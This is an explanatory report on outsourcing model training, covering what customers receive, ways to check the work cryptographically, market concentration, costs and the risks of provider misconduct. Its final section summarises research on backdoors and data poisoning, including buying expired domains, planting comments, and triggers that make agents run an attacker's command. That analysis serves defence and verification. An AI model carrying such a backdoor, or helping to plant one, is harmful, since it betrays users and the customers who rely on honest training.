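# Outsourced model training: who controls the training data and how customers can check it

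## What customers buy when someone else trains the model

In outsourced model training, one organisation pays another to train, adapt or run a machine-learning model. Such services are usually called machine learning as a service (MLaaS). Customers use them because few organisations have the hardware, data and expertise that training needs. However, the computation happens on the provider's machines, and the user "sees only the result", as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts it. How much more a customer can see depends on what it has bought.

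### From raw data to a model in use

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages, and different organisations sometimes carry out different stages.

Developers and data workers first collect text, images or other material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. Some of the material needs labels, such as a person's judgement of which answer is better, and labelling takes a lot of human work. Many parties can contribute to one dataset. According to *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025), data creators write, record or label the material, hosts such as social media platforms and paper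 archives store it, aggregators define collections, and data users train models on them. An aggregator doesn't have to store any of the material, since its collection may be just a list of web addresses.

Base training, also called pre-training, comes next. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad abilities but is not specialised for a particular task. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a smaller, specific dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images. After that, a developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat interface and a filter for harmful content, and a host runs it on servers that answer users' requests. Running a trained model is called inference. Developers often continue fine-tuning a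 model after release.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) names typical firms for each part of this work. NVIDIA, AMD and TSMC design or make chips. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computing capacity. Scale AI and Mercor supply and annotate data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI and Mistral provide the large models that application builders and other businesses adapt. Intermediaries process data or fine-tune, monitor or deploy models for others, although the large infrastructure firms often supply these services too, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025).

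One firm often fills several of these roles. A cloud company may rent out the machines, train its own base model on them, fine-tune that model for a customer and host the result. Cen and colleagues built their map from more than 13,000 public documents, which omit private deals, so a customer may not find its own provider's suppliers on it.

### The hospital's order

In a hypothetical example, a hospital group wants a model suited to its own clinical notes. It has 128,000 de-identified notes of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. It pays a provider to fine-tune a base model with 8 billion weights in 1,000 training steps of 128 notes each, so training should use every note exactly once. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a similar customer, an education start-up that pays a trainer to fine-tune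 a 70-billion-parameter model on its own curated data.

A training step works as follows. The provider's machines feed 128 notes to the model, which at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The machines compare those probabilities with the tokens that do come next and compute the loss, a single number for how wrong the model was:

loss = −(average of log *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token.

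They then work out the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally they move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

Someone chooses the learning rate, the number of steps and the number of notes in each step before training starts. The order of the notes also affects the result, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

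A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. The hospital's contract requires one every 50 steps, which gives 20 checkpoints, with 6,400 notes used between one and the next. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, a full checkpoint is about 16 gigabytes. It can be far smaller if the provider trains only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a fixed base model. The notes, their order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints together form the training transcript, the provider's account of how it produced the model.

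### Five purchases

The hospital could get to a working model by several commercial routes, and they leave very different things in its hands.

A customer that rents hardware pays for time on a cloud firm's machines and does the rest itself. Its engineers install the software, load the base model and the notes, start the run and save the checkpoints.

With managed training, the hospital still decides how the model is trained, but the provider runs the machines. In SageMaker AI, for example, AWS sets up the computers, while the customer supplies a dataset and either picks a built-in algorithm or brings its own training script. AWS saves the finished model to a storage location the customer names in the job request. According to AWS's *Checkpoints in Amazon SageMaker AI*, a customer that brings its own script must include code to save checkpoints. A hospital that forgets to do this may have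 the final model but no record of its weights during training.

With a fine-tuning API (application programming interface, a set of commands that one program sends to another), the provider does more of the work. It supplies the base model and computing power, the customer supplies its data and knowledge of the field, and users access the resulting model as a hosted service. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI models on their own legal data and now sell assistants to attorneys.

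Customers may receive little back from the company that trains their model. AWS's *Analyze the results of a model customization job* explains that Amazon Bedrock gives the customer a file with the loss at each step, while the custom model stays in storage that AWS manages. A checkpoint record in OpenAI's *Checkpoints* contains a name, a step number and some loss and accuracy figures, but no file of weights. The hospital could send prompts to such a checkpoint without possessing it.

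Some fine-tuning APIs are more open. On Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a service for open-weight models, the customer writes the training loop and calls one command to compute the gradients and another to update the weights, the two halves of the training step above. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, and the customer can download the trained weights. Having the weights also matters when a provider withdraws its service. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it on 7 May 2026, will accept no new jobs even from active customers from 6 January 2027, and shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base models. A customer's fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will therefore shut down on 14 January 2027, and the customer has no weights to take elsewhere.

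A hospital can also download a model whose developer has already trained it and published its weights, often for free. The hospital then has the whole model and can run it where it likes, but it took no part in the training and knows only what the developer chose to publish about the training. An inference API gives the customer the least, because the hospital sends a prompt to a model that the provider runs and gets back only an answer.

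Customers can combine these options. The hospital might download open weights, fine-tune them on rented machines and then pay for hosting. *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* explains that AWS accepts uploads of customised open-weight models. The hospital would then know a great deal about the training but would have to trust the host about which model answers its requests.

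| Purchase | Training data | Training code | Checkpoints | Final weights | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented hardware | Customer's own | Customer's own | Customer saves and holds them | Customer holds them | Customer's own |
| Managed training | Customer's own | Customer's script, or the provider's built-in algorithm | In the customer's storage, if the script saves them | In the customer's storage | Provider's service delivers them to the customer |
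| Fine-tuning API | Customer's own, though it cannot see whether the provider added or dropped any | Usually the provider's and hidden; on Tinker the customer writes the loop | Usually a name and a few scores; on Tinker the customer can save weights | Usually with the provider; Tinker allows download | Loss at each step, as the provider reports it |
| Downloaded open weights | Only what the developer publishes | Only what the developer publishes | Only what the developer publishes | Customer holds them | Only what the developer publishes |
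| Inference API | Hidden | Hidden | None | Hidden | Customer's own prompts and the answers |

In the first three rows, "training data" means the hospital's notes. If training starts from someone else's base model, as it almost certainly will, the data behind that model is as obscure as in the fourth row.

The checks a customer can make depend largely on its row in the table. If the hospital has the data, code and checkpoints, it can ask an independent party to repeat part of the run. If it has only the final weights, it can examine the model's internals and confirm later that nobody has altered the file, but it cannot reconstruct the training. A customer of an inference API can only send prompts and study the answers. A customer that rents hardware still relies on someone else to operate the machines, so its files are strong evidence of what it asked for and somewhat weaker evidence of what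 ran. A customer that wants more than its row lists has to ask before signing, because the provider cannot later produce checkpoints it never saved.

### Hashes, Merkle trees, commitments and signatures

Several of these checks rely on a few cryptographic tools. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to construct two files with the same hash under a sound modern formula. If the hospital records the hash of a 16-gigabyte model on delivery, it can recompute the hash a year later to check whether the file has changed. A mismatch would not show whether one weight had been altered or the entire model had been replaced.

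A single hash over all 128,000 notes would be awkward, because checking one note would mean fetching the rest. A Merkle tree avoids this. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, define it as a tree in which every node above the bottom row is a hash of its children. With four notes it looks like this, where H stands for the hash formula:

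```
                    root = H(P, Q)
                   /              \
           P = H(A, B)          Q = H(C, D)
            /       \            /       \
      A = H(n1) B = H(n2)  C = H(n3) D = H(n4)
          |         |          |         |
        note 1    note 2     note 3    note 4
```

The root fixes all four notes and their order. To show that note 3 belongs to the collection, the provider hands over the note with two hashes, D and P. The checker computes C from the note, Q from C and D, and the root from P and Q, then compares the result with the root it already has. Notes 1, 2 and 4 stay private. The number of extra hashes grows very slowly with the collection, and is at most 17 for the hospital's 128,000 notes. The specification also puts one marker in front of the data for bottom-row hashes and a different marker for all other hashes, so that nobody can pass off an inner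 node as an item. Srivastava and colleagues put checkpoints instead of notes at the bottom of the tree, so that one short value fixes the course of a whole training run.

A published root serves as a commitment. Xia and colleagues describe a commitment as a way to lock a large piece of data into a short fingerprint, so that its author can no longer change the data but can still reveal chosen parts and prove that they match. With a plain hash, anyone who guesses the exact wording of a short clinical note can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the results. Commitments to sensitive items therefore mix a secret random number into each item before hashing.

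A digital signature links a file to its signer. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the file and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the key holder signed that exact file. If the provider signs the root, it cannot plausibly claim later that it meant a different dataset. But it could still sign one root for the hospital and another for an auditor. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own design, where a dishonest log operator can show different clients inconsistent versions of the log. A newer draft standard, IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), combines the issuer's signature on its log with signatures from outside parties that verify the log's operation. The hospital could similarly have an auditor sign the root too.

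All of these tools protect a record once someone has made it. A root over the hospital's notes fixes which notes the parties agreed on, but it does not show that the provider trained on them or that the notes were good.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Customers tend to ask whether they can trust a model, which combines three questions that need separate answers: what data went into it, whether the provider followed the agreed procedure, and whether the delivered model is safe to use.

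Even if the hospital establishes that the provider used only its notes, the provider may have stopped at step 600 to save money, leaving 51,200 notes unused. Srivastava and colleagues list under-training among the things a dishonest trainer might do, and Xia and colleagues mention fine-tuning services that skip part of the user's data or change the settings. The loss file would not necessarily reveal an early stop, since the provider writes it.

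Now suppose that the provider ran every step as agreed, under a contract that also called for 5,000 public medical articles identified by web address. After the parties agreed on the list, but before the provider downloaded the articles, the owner of one website replaced its pages. The provider therefore trained on text that nobody had approved. When an attacker deliberately arranges such a change, it is called split-view poisoning.

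In the third case, the hospital's doctors test the finished model for a month and correctly find that its answers are sound. The provider may still have added another client's patient notes to the training data to improve the results. If so, the dataset breaks the contract and possibly the law, even though the model is safe for patients.

Even good answers about both the data and the training procedure do not establish that a model is safe. The hospital's notes may faithfully record a dosing practice that doctors have since abandoned. The base model may also have contained a backdoor before fine-tuning began, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Customers can test the model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that test results before deployment do not reliably predict how a system will perform, or what risks it will pose,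 in real use.

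## Who holds training data and computing power, and when customers outsource

A few firms hold a large share of the world's rentable computing power, along with data that nobody else can access. This largely explains why so few organisations train base models, but it explains much less about a job like the hospital's, where the computing power costs about nine dollars.

### Computing power

Customers worldwide spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). AWS took 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, together 61%. Their order could still change. AWS lost three percentage points in a year and Google gained three, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).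 Anthropic and SpaceX/xAI, which develop their own models, entered the ten largest providers with 2% and 3%. ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026) reports that the 40 largest providers in the second quarter included nine "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware.

These shares are only a rough guide to who can train models. AI-specific services make up about a third of the market, and the rest includes ordinary storage and hosting. The figures also leave out machines a company keeps for its own models, because those bring in no cloud revenue.

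The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition in the cloud market was not working well. In the UK and the European Economic Area, Microsoft and AWS each supplied 30–40% of basic cloud infrastructure (processing, storage and networking) in 2024, while Google supplied 5–10%. New firms struggle to enter because they must first spend large sums on data centres. Fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a year, partly because providers charge egress fees for moving data to another cloud. Switching is also hard because services differ in their features and interfaces, and staff who know one cloud do not necessarily know another.

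Egress fees affect verification as well as price. The hospital's 20 full checkpoints total about 320 gigabytes, and sending them to an auditor on another cloud may incur a fee. An auditor on the same cloud may avoid the fee but would rely on the same cloud operator as the provider.

The CMA did not think AI had yet changed competition between cloud firms much. It found that a few customers, mainly model developers, rented most of the specialised AI hardware. However, its decision dates from July 2025, and the market has grown by more than half since then.

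Chips tie customers to suppliers too. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's programming platform, CUDA, works only with NVIDIA chips. Code that depends on CUDA therefore needs changes before it can run on other hardware. At the time of the report, customers could use the AI chips designed by Amazon, Google and Microsoft only through those companies' clouds. Google has since begun selling its chips to other data-centre operators, according to TelecomTV.

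Few newcomers could spend as much as Microsoft or Alphabet. Microsoft's capital expenditure reached $19 billion in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud and AI, and Alphabet's reached $13 billion. The cloud market has more than doubled in value since then.

### Training data

Meta trained Llama 3, an open-weight model, on more than 15 trillion tokens, which FTC staff estimate is about as much text as 112 million novels. Much of the text in such datasets comes from the public web. Any organisation with a crawler (a program that copies web pages) can in principle collect this text, but developers have already used a large portion of it, and more website owners now refuse access.

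In 2024, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, measured these refusals in C4, a widely used collection of web text. It found that in about a year site owners had placed roughly 5% of C4's tokens off limits to crawlers. The share was about 28% among the most important and actively maintained sources. Site owners usually state such limits in a file called robots.txt, which a crawler can ignore. The limits also don't affect copies that developers made earlier, so they probably favour companies that started collecting early.

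Other data never reaches the public web. The cloud firms in the FTC study also run search engines, social networks, advertising systems and office software, which hold text that outsiders cannot see, such as direct messages and form entries. Some of their other material is public but legally or technically protected against scraping. A firm may not be free to train on everything it stores, but it may be able to use data that its competitors cannot. Meta, for instance, has trained its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

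Developers can also pay for data. OpenAI announced a partnership with the publisher Axel Springer in December 2023, and other developers have licensed content from rights holders or bought it from data brokers. If a licence is exclusive, other developers cannot buy the same material. Non-exclusive licences also favour developers with large budgets.

Human judgements are another expensive input. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common kind of fine-tuning, people rank several answers from a model, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones people preferred. Developers often hire contractors to do the ranking, so a chatbot company's customer may depend on the judgement of annotators who work for neither the customer nor the chatbot company.

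Unusually, the hospital owns data that the large firms lack. Its 128 million tokens would be less than one part in 100,000 of Llama 3's training data, but web text contains few real clinical notes. The hospital's data is therefore valuable in negotiating with the provider, and the hospital has good reason to control what else the provider does with the data.

### Ties between cloud firms and model developers

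Comparing competing providers, or having one check another, is harder for customers when the providers own parts of each other. The FTC staff examined three partnerships using internal documents that the companies had to hand over. By the staff's count of public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The developers in turn committed to spend billions of dollars on their investors' clouds, so some of the investment returned to the investors as revenue.

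The contracts also affected what customers could buy. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. It also could not reserve substantially better models for its own customers.

At least one cloud firm also had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. At least one developer sought or planned to seek training data from its cloud partner's products. The staff anonymised many of these details and did not offer a formal legal or economic analysis. Their documents end in September 2024, so some terms may have changed.

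The pattern extends beyond those three deals. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) describes the CMA's separate work on foundation models (large base models), which identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA. The CMA worried that firms with critical inputs might restrict access to them, and that firms with a strong position in consumer or business markets might steer customers towards particular models. Partnerships could make both problems worse.

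None of this shows that a particular provider would misuse a customer's notes. But the hospital should ask a prospective auditor who has invested in it, whose machines it rents and whether it sells services for the provider.

### What training costs

A simple rule gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the gradient takes about four more. The rule leaves out some work that grows with the length of each document, but this is minor for notes of 1,000 tokens.

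Suppose that the hospital wanted to train its own 8-billion-parameter base model on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 3. ("Parameters" is another word for weights.) The run would take

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

A modern AI chip, or GPU, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the rated peak of NVIDIA's H100. At that rate, the run would take 1.8 billion seconds, or 500,000 hours, on one GPU. A thousand GPUs working together would need about three weeks.

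The fine-tuning job uses the same formula with 128 million tokens:

6 × 8 billion × 128 million ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁸ operations.

| | Base training | Hospital's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 128 million |
| Operations | 7.2 × 10²³ | 6.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| GPU-hours | 500,000 | 4.3 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $1 million | $9 |
| Cost at $5 per GPU-hour | $2.5 million | $21 |

The two hourly prices are illustrative, and a customer should replace them with its own quote. Quotes vary a lot with the length of the commitment. FTC staff found that Google advertised discounts of around 56% on some GPU services for three-year commitments, which would bring a list price of $4.55 down to $2. Large customers also negotiate private discounts. A hospital that needs a few GPU-hours will probably pay closer to the list price, but each extra dollar per hour adds only about $4 to its bill.

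The base-training figure is too low to use as a budget, because it covers one successful run of a small model and leaves out data collection, failed experiments, testing and salaries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Very few organisations can afford this, so the concentration of computing power matters a great deal for the largest models.

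The fine-tuning figure also leaves out some costs, mainly labor. Someone has to de-identify the notes, decide what a good answer looks like, choose the settings and notice when a result is wrong. An hour of a specialist's time would probably cost more than the whole training run. If the provider trains only a LoRA adapter, it can skip calculating gradients for the fixed weights, which lowers the computing cost to about $6.

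The scarce inputs for fine-tuning are the base model, suitable data and skill. The hospital already has the data. It can afford to run the job 20 times with different settings, which costs about $170 at the lower price, and to pay someone to repeat the run as a check.

Stopping the hospital's job at step 600 instead of step 1,000 would save the provider about $3.40 in computing, which gives it little reason to cheat on one small job. It might still stop early across thousands of jobs, or because of a software fault. Stopping the base-training run 60% of the way through would save it $400,000.

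Running the finished model can cost far more than fine-tuning it. Renting one GPU continuously at $2 an hour costs the hospital $17,520 a year. If doctors use the model only occasionally, a shared service that charges per request may be much cheaper, so the hospital may have a good financial reason to outsource hosting even if it does the training itself.

### Open models and open data

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. Fortune (2026) describes open models as increasingly challenging the closed systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. For a narrow task such as summarising clinical notes, a general lead of a few months may make no difference. The hospital can find out by testing both kinds of model on notes it keeps out of training.

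Many developers who publish weights keep the training data to themselves, but a few projects are more open. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and checkpoints of its OLMo models. Apertus, a Swiss project led by two universities and the national supercomputing centre, documents and releases what others need to reproduce its training data. The Common Pile is a large collection of text that is openly licensed or in the public domain, and its creators have trained models on it to show that such text can be enough for training.

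These projects weaken the claim that only large companies can assemble a training dataset. They also let customers such as the hospital search the base model's training text for outdated medical guidance, which they could not do if the data were secret. But fully open models have generally been less capable than the strongest open-weight ones, and a public dataset can still contain errors or material that someone planted. The hospital may have to choose between a somewhat better model and one whose training data it can examine.

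Many customers find open models on Hugging Face, which NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy for $12.93 billion. The platform holds more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and over 200,000 companies use it. NVIDIA promised to keep it open to models from every developer and said users would not need NVIDIA hardware.

NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face had not gone through by November 2026. US Justice Department officials have asked whether it would let NVIDIA capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who made the promises as NVIDIA's chief executive, has since resigned. Hugging Face's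 chief executive has said its work on open models will continue.

A customer can cheaply protect itself against a change in the platform's policy. If the hospital saves its own copy of the base model, with the licence and a hash, it can keep using that copy whatever happens to the platform, though it would still depend on the platform for new models and corrections.

### A public data trust

Some researchers would rather change who controls the data. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose a national data trust, in which trustees would manage training data for the public. The trust would collect web text and data from human annotators, then license both to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. It would also check that participating developers used only the trust's data.

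Chan and colleagues argue that developers have no reason to negotiate with one person who withholds a few posts, because the loss makes no noticeable difference to a model. But a body that controlled access to most of the useful text could set terms. They suggest it could require audits and put royalties into funds for artists and other contributors. They cite Canada's levy on cassettes and CDs, which supports Canadian musicians, as a precedent.

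The proposal depends on developers having no better source of data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that creating such a trust would take a lot of political will, and that text written by models could reduce the need for human data. The FTC staff, however, note some evidence that training on model-written text may make later models worse. A trust founded now also could not retrieve data that developers have already copied, and would have to rely on law or strong incentives to stop them from using it.

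The proposal would help customers most by having a public body check the training data. The hospital cannot investigate a base model's 15 trillion tokens by itself, but a public body could do so once on behalf of all customers. The trust would still need a way to establish that a developer had used no other data, a problem customers already face today.

### Terms that matter in a fine-tuning contract

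The most obvious difference between fine-tuning services is whether customers can take their trained model elsewhere. SageMaker AI and Tinker allow this, but OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock do not. An adapter downloaded from Tinker is useful only with the exact base model it was made for, so the hospital also needs a copy of that base model.

A service that lets customers export weights does not necessarily set stricter limits on the provider's reuse of the notes. Since March 2023, OpenAI's policy has been not to train on data that customers send through its API unless they opt in. When AWS announced Bedrock the following month, it said it would not train the underlying models on customers' data. With any service, the hospital should check the terms in force on the day it signs and attach them to the contract. FTC staff have warned that a company that quietly changes its terms may be acting unfairly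 or deceptively, but later action by a regulator would not remove the notes from any other model trained on them.

A promise not to "train on customer data" may also be too narrow. The provider could still keep copies of the notes to investigate abuse, show them to contractors or use the fine-tuned model's answers to train another model. The contract should therefore name the notes, prompts, answers and fine-tuned weights, and state who may use each, for what purpose and for how long.

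### When the hospital should outsource

The hospital has little reason to train its own base model. It would need at least a million dollars of computing, trillions of tokens and a specialist team, and the result would probably be worse than a model it could download for free. A national health service or a group of research institutes might choose to train one if it needed to know everything that went into the model.

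Fine-tuning is a closer decision. If a closed model does much better on the hospital's own test notes, the hospital may reasonably accept a service that keeps the weights, as long as it can tolerate losing the model when the service shuts down. If an open-weight model does about as well, the closed service offers mostly convenience, and the hospital would lose most of its ways to check the work by using it.

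A customer that lacks the skill to train a model has good reason to outsource, but it doesn't have to give the provider control of the machines. The hospital can hire a provider's engineers to work inside a cloud account that the hospital controls. The engineers would choose the settings and write the code, while the notes, logs, checkpoints and final weights stayed in the hospital's storage. This takes more staff time than using a fine-tuning API, and the hospital still relies on the cloud operator, but it would have the files that an independent checker needs.

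## What can go wrong between the data and the delivered model

A checker who has the notes, logs, checkpoints and weights still needs to know what to look for. A provider may depart from the contract by mistake, to save money or to harm the customer. A provider that follows the contract exactly may still deliver a harmful model if someone else tampered with the data before training.

Some departures hardly affect a model's average score. Suppose the provider's software drops the longest 2% of the hospital's notes (2,560 notes), which probably describe the most complicated patients. If the model then summarises 90% of ordinary notes correctly but only 60% of long ones, its overall score is 89.4%. A hospital that looks only at the average will probably miss the problem.

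| Deviation | Who could cause it | Possible harm | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data added | Provider, or a contractor that prepares the data | Behaviour the customer did not ask for; breach of contract | Extra items in the training records; weights that differ from those of a repeated run |
| Data left out | Provider, on purpose or through a faulty filter | Poor results on the missing kinds of case | Gaps in the record of which notes each step used; low scores on those cases |
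| Data swapped | Provider, or whoever controls a website on the agreed list | Training on text that nobody approved | A hash that no longer matches |
| Training cut short | Provider, to save money or through a fault | Lower accuracy | Missing late checkpoints; sometimes a higher loss on the customer's own test notes |
| Different base model | Provider, for instance to use a cheaper one | Unknown training data, weaknesses and licence terms | Starting weights with the wrong hash; through an API, only differences in the answers |
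| Backdoor | Provider, a rogue employee or the base model's developer | Anyone who knows the trigger can control the output | Often none in ordinary tests |
| Unlicensed or personal data | Provider, a data supplier, or a customer that de-identifies its notes badly | Legal claims; disclosure of private details | Missing licence records; passages that the model repeats |
| Poisoned source data that the provider missed | Outsiders who can change web pages; annotators | A backdoor or a bias | Poisoned items in the dataset, though they may look ordinary |

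Poisoned source data is especially hard to detect by repeating the training, because an auditor who uses the same data will get the same poisoned model. A perfect match would only confirm that the provider followed the procedure.

Damage on a large scale is easier to notice. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted text with matching models trained on clean text. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. On clean test text, the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

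Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*,

where *ε* is the corrupted share of the training data, and *C* and *a* vary with the model's size and the stage of training. A customer would need a matching clean model to calculate Δ, however. The corrupted shares were also larger than those in studies of targeted attacks, which can leave ordinary performance almost unchanged.

### Backdoors from a dishonest trainer

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) treats outsourced training as a supply-chain risk. A hypothetical customer sends a trainer the design of a neural network and the training data, and accepts the finished model only if it reaches a target accuracy on examples the customer has kept back. The trainer can add data, change the settings or even write the weights by hand.

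The researchers built detectors for US traffic signs using a dataset of 8,612 images, with stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. On ordinary images, an honestly trained detector averaged 90.0% accuracy and three backdoored ones averaged between 87.1% and 90.2%, so a customer could easily have accepted any of them. When a stop sign had the sticker on it, each backdoored detector classified it as a speed-limit sign more than 90% of the time. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and a backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

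They then adapted a backdoored US detector to Swedish signs, as a customer might adapt a downloaded model, by retraining only the last layers on clean images. The new detector was 74.9% accurate on ordinary signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A detector adapted from a US model without a backdoor was 72.7% accurate on ordinary signs and 70.2% accurate on signs with the trigger. Strengthening the backdoor cut accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3%.

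The backdoor therefore survived retraining, though in a much weaker form. The hospital's case is similar in that training only a LoRA adapter would leave the base model's weights unchanged, including any that implement a backdoor.

### Poisoned web data

An outsider who never deals with the provider can also affect a model through data poisoning, which means placing examples in training data to change how the model behaves. Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and an address stays on the list when its website changes hands. In split-view poisoning, an attacker takes over a listed website and changes its content. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten image datasets of this kind and found that each included images listed at domains that had since expired. An attacker could have bought control of 0.01%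 of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60.

The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset, 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of cases. They also bought several expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests to them. Their server returned only error messages, but they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

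Wikipedia's editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy permanently.

If one lapsed domain hosted 50 of the hospital's 5,000 medical articles, whoever bought the domain could rewrite 1% of the articles. A hash of each article, stored beside its address, would reveal the change.

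Attackers don't necessarily need to own a page either, since many sites publish visitors' comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training dataset. They scanned 181,857 web pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. Software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying the three gives

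0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

This share is small, but Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training dataset. The true rate may be lower, because the researchers inserted the comments into saved copies of pages, where moderators had no chance to delete them. The rate also depends heavily on where the text is placed, and text placed in online advertisements did not reach the extracted text at all.

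### How many poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger datasets harder to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

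The backdoor worked at every model size tested when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not noticeably weaken the backdoor. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Gibberish is easy to measure, but an attacker would more likely want a less obvious output, such as a wrong drug dose. The study tested few behaviours, so 250 poisoned documents is not a general threshold.

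The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the hospital ordered. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples affected whether the attack worked far more than their share of the data did, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The hospital therefore shouldn't expect its 128,000 notes to prevent a small number of planted ones from having an effect.

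### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Training after the poisoning, including the hospital's own fine-tuning, may weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly made one attack less successful, but they did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

Other results conflict on whether the effects of poisoning survive later training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of a model's base-training data with four different aims. The attacks that made the model produce useless output, promote false beliefs and reveal hidden prompts survived later training. The fourth, meant to bypass safety training, did not persist as strongly. However, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports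 that later training on clean human preferences deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

Most worryingly, poisoned training data can make an agent, a model that carries out actions on a computer, issue an attacker's command. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. When the trigger was text that could occur in normal use, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate for the largest agent was only 10.5%.

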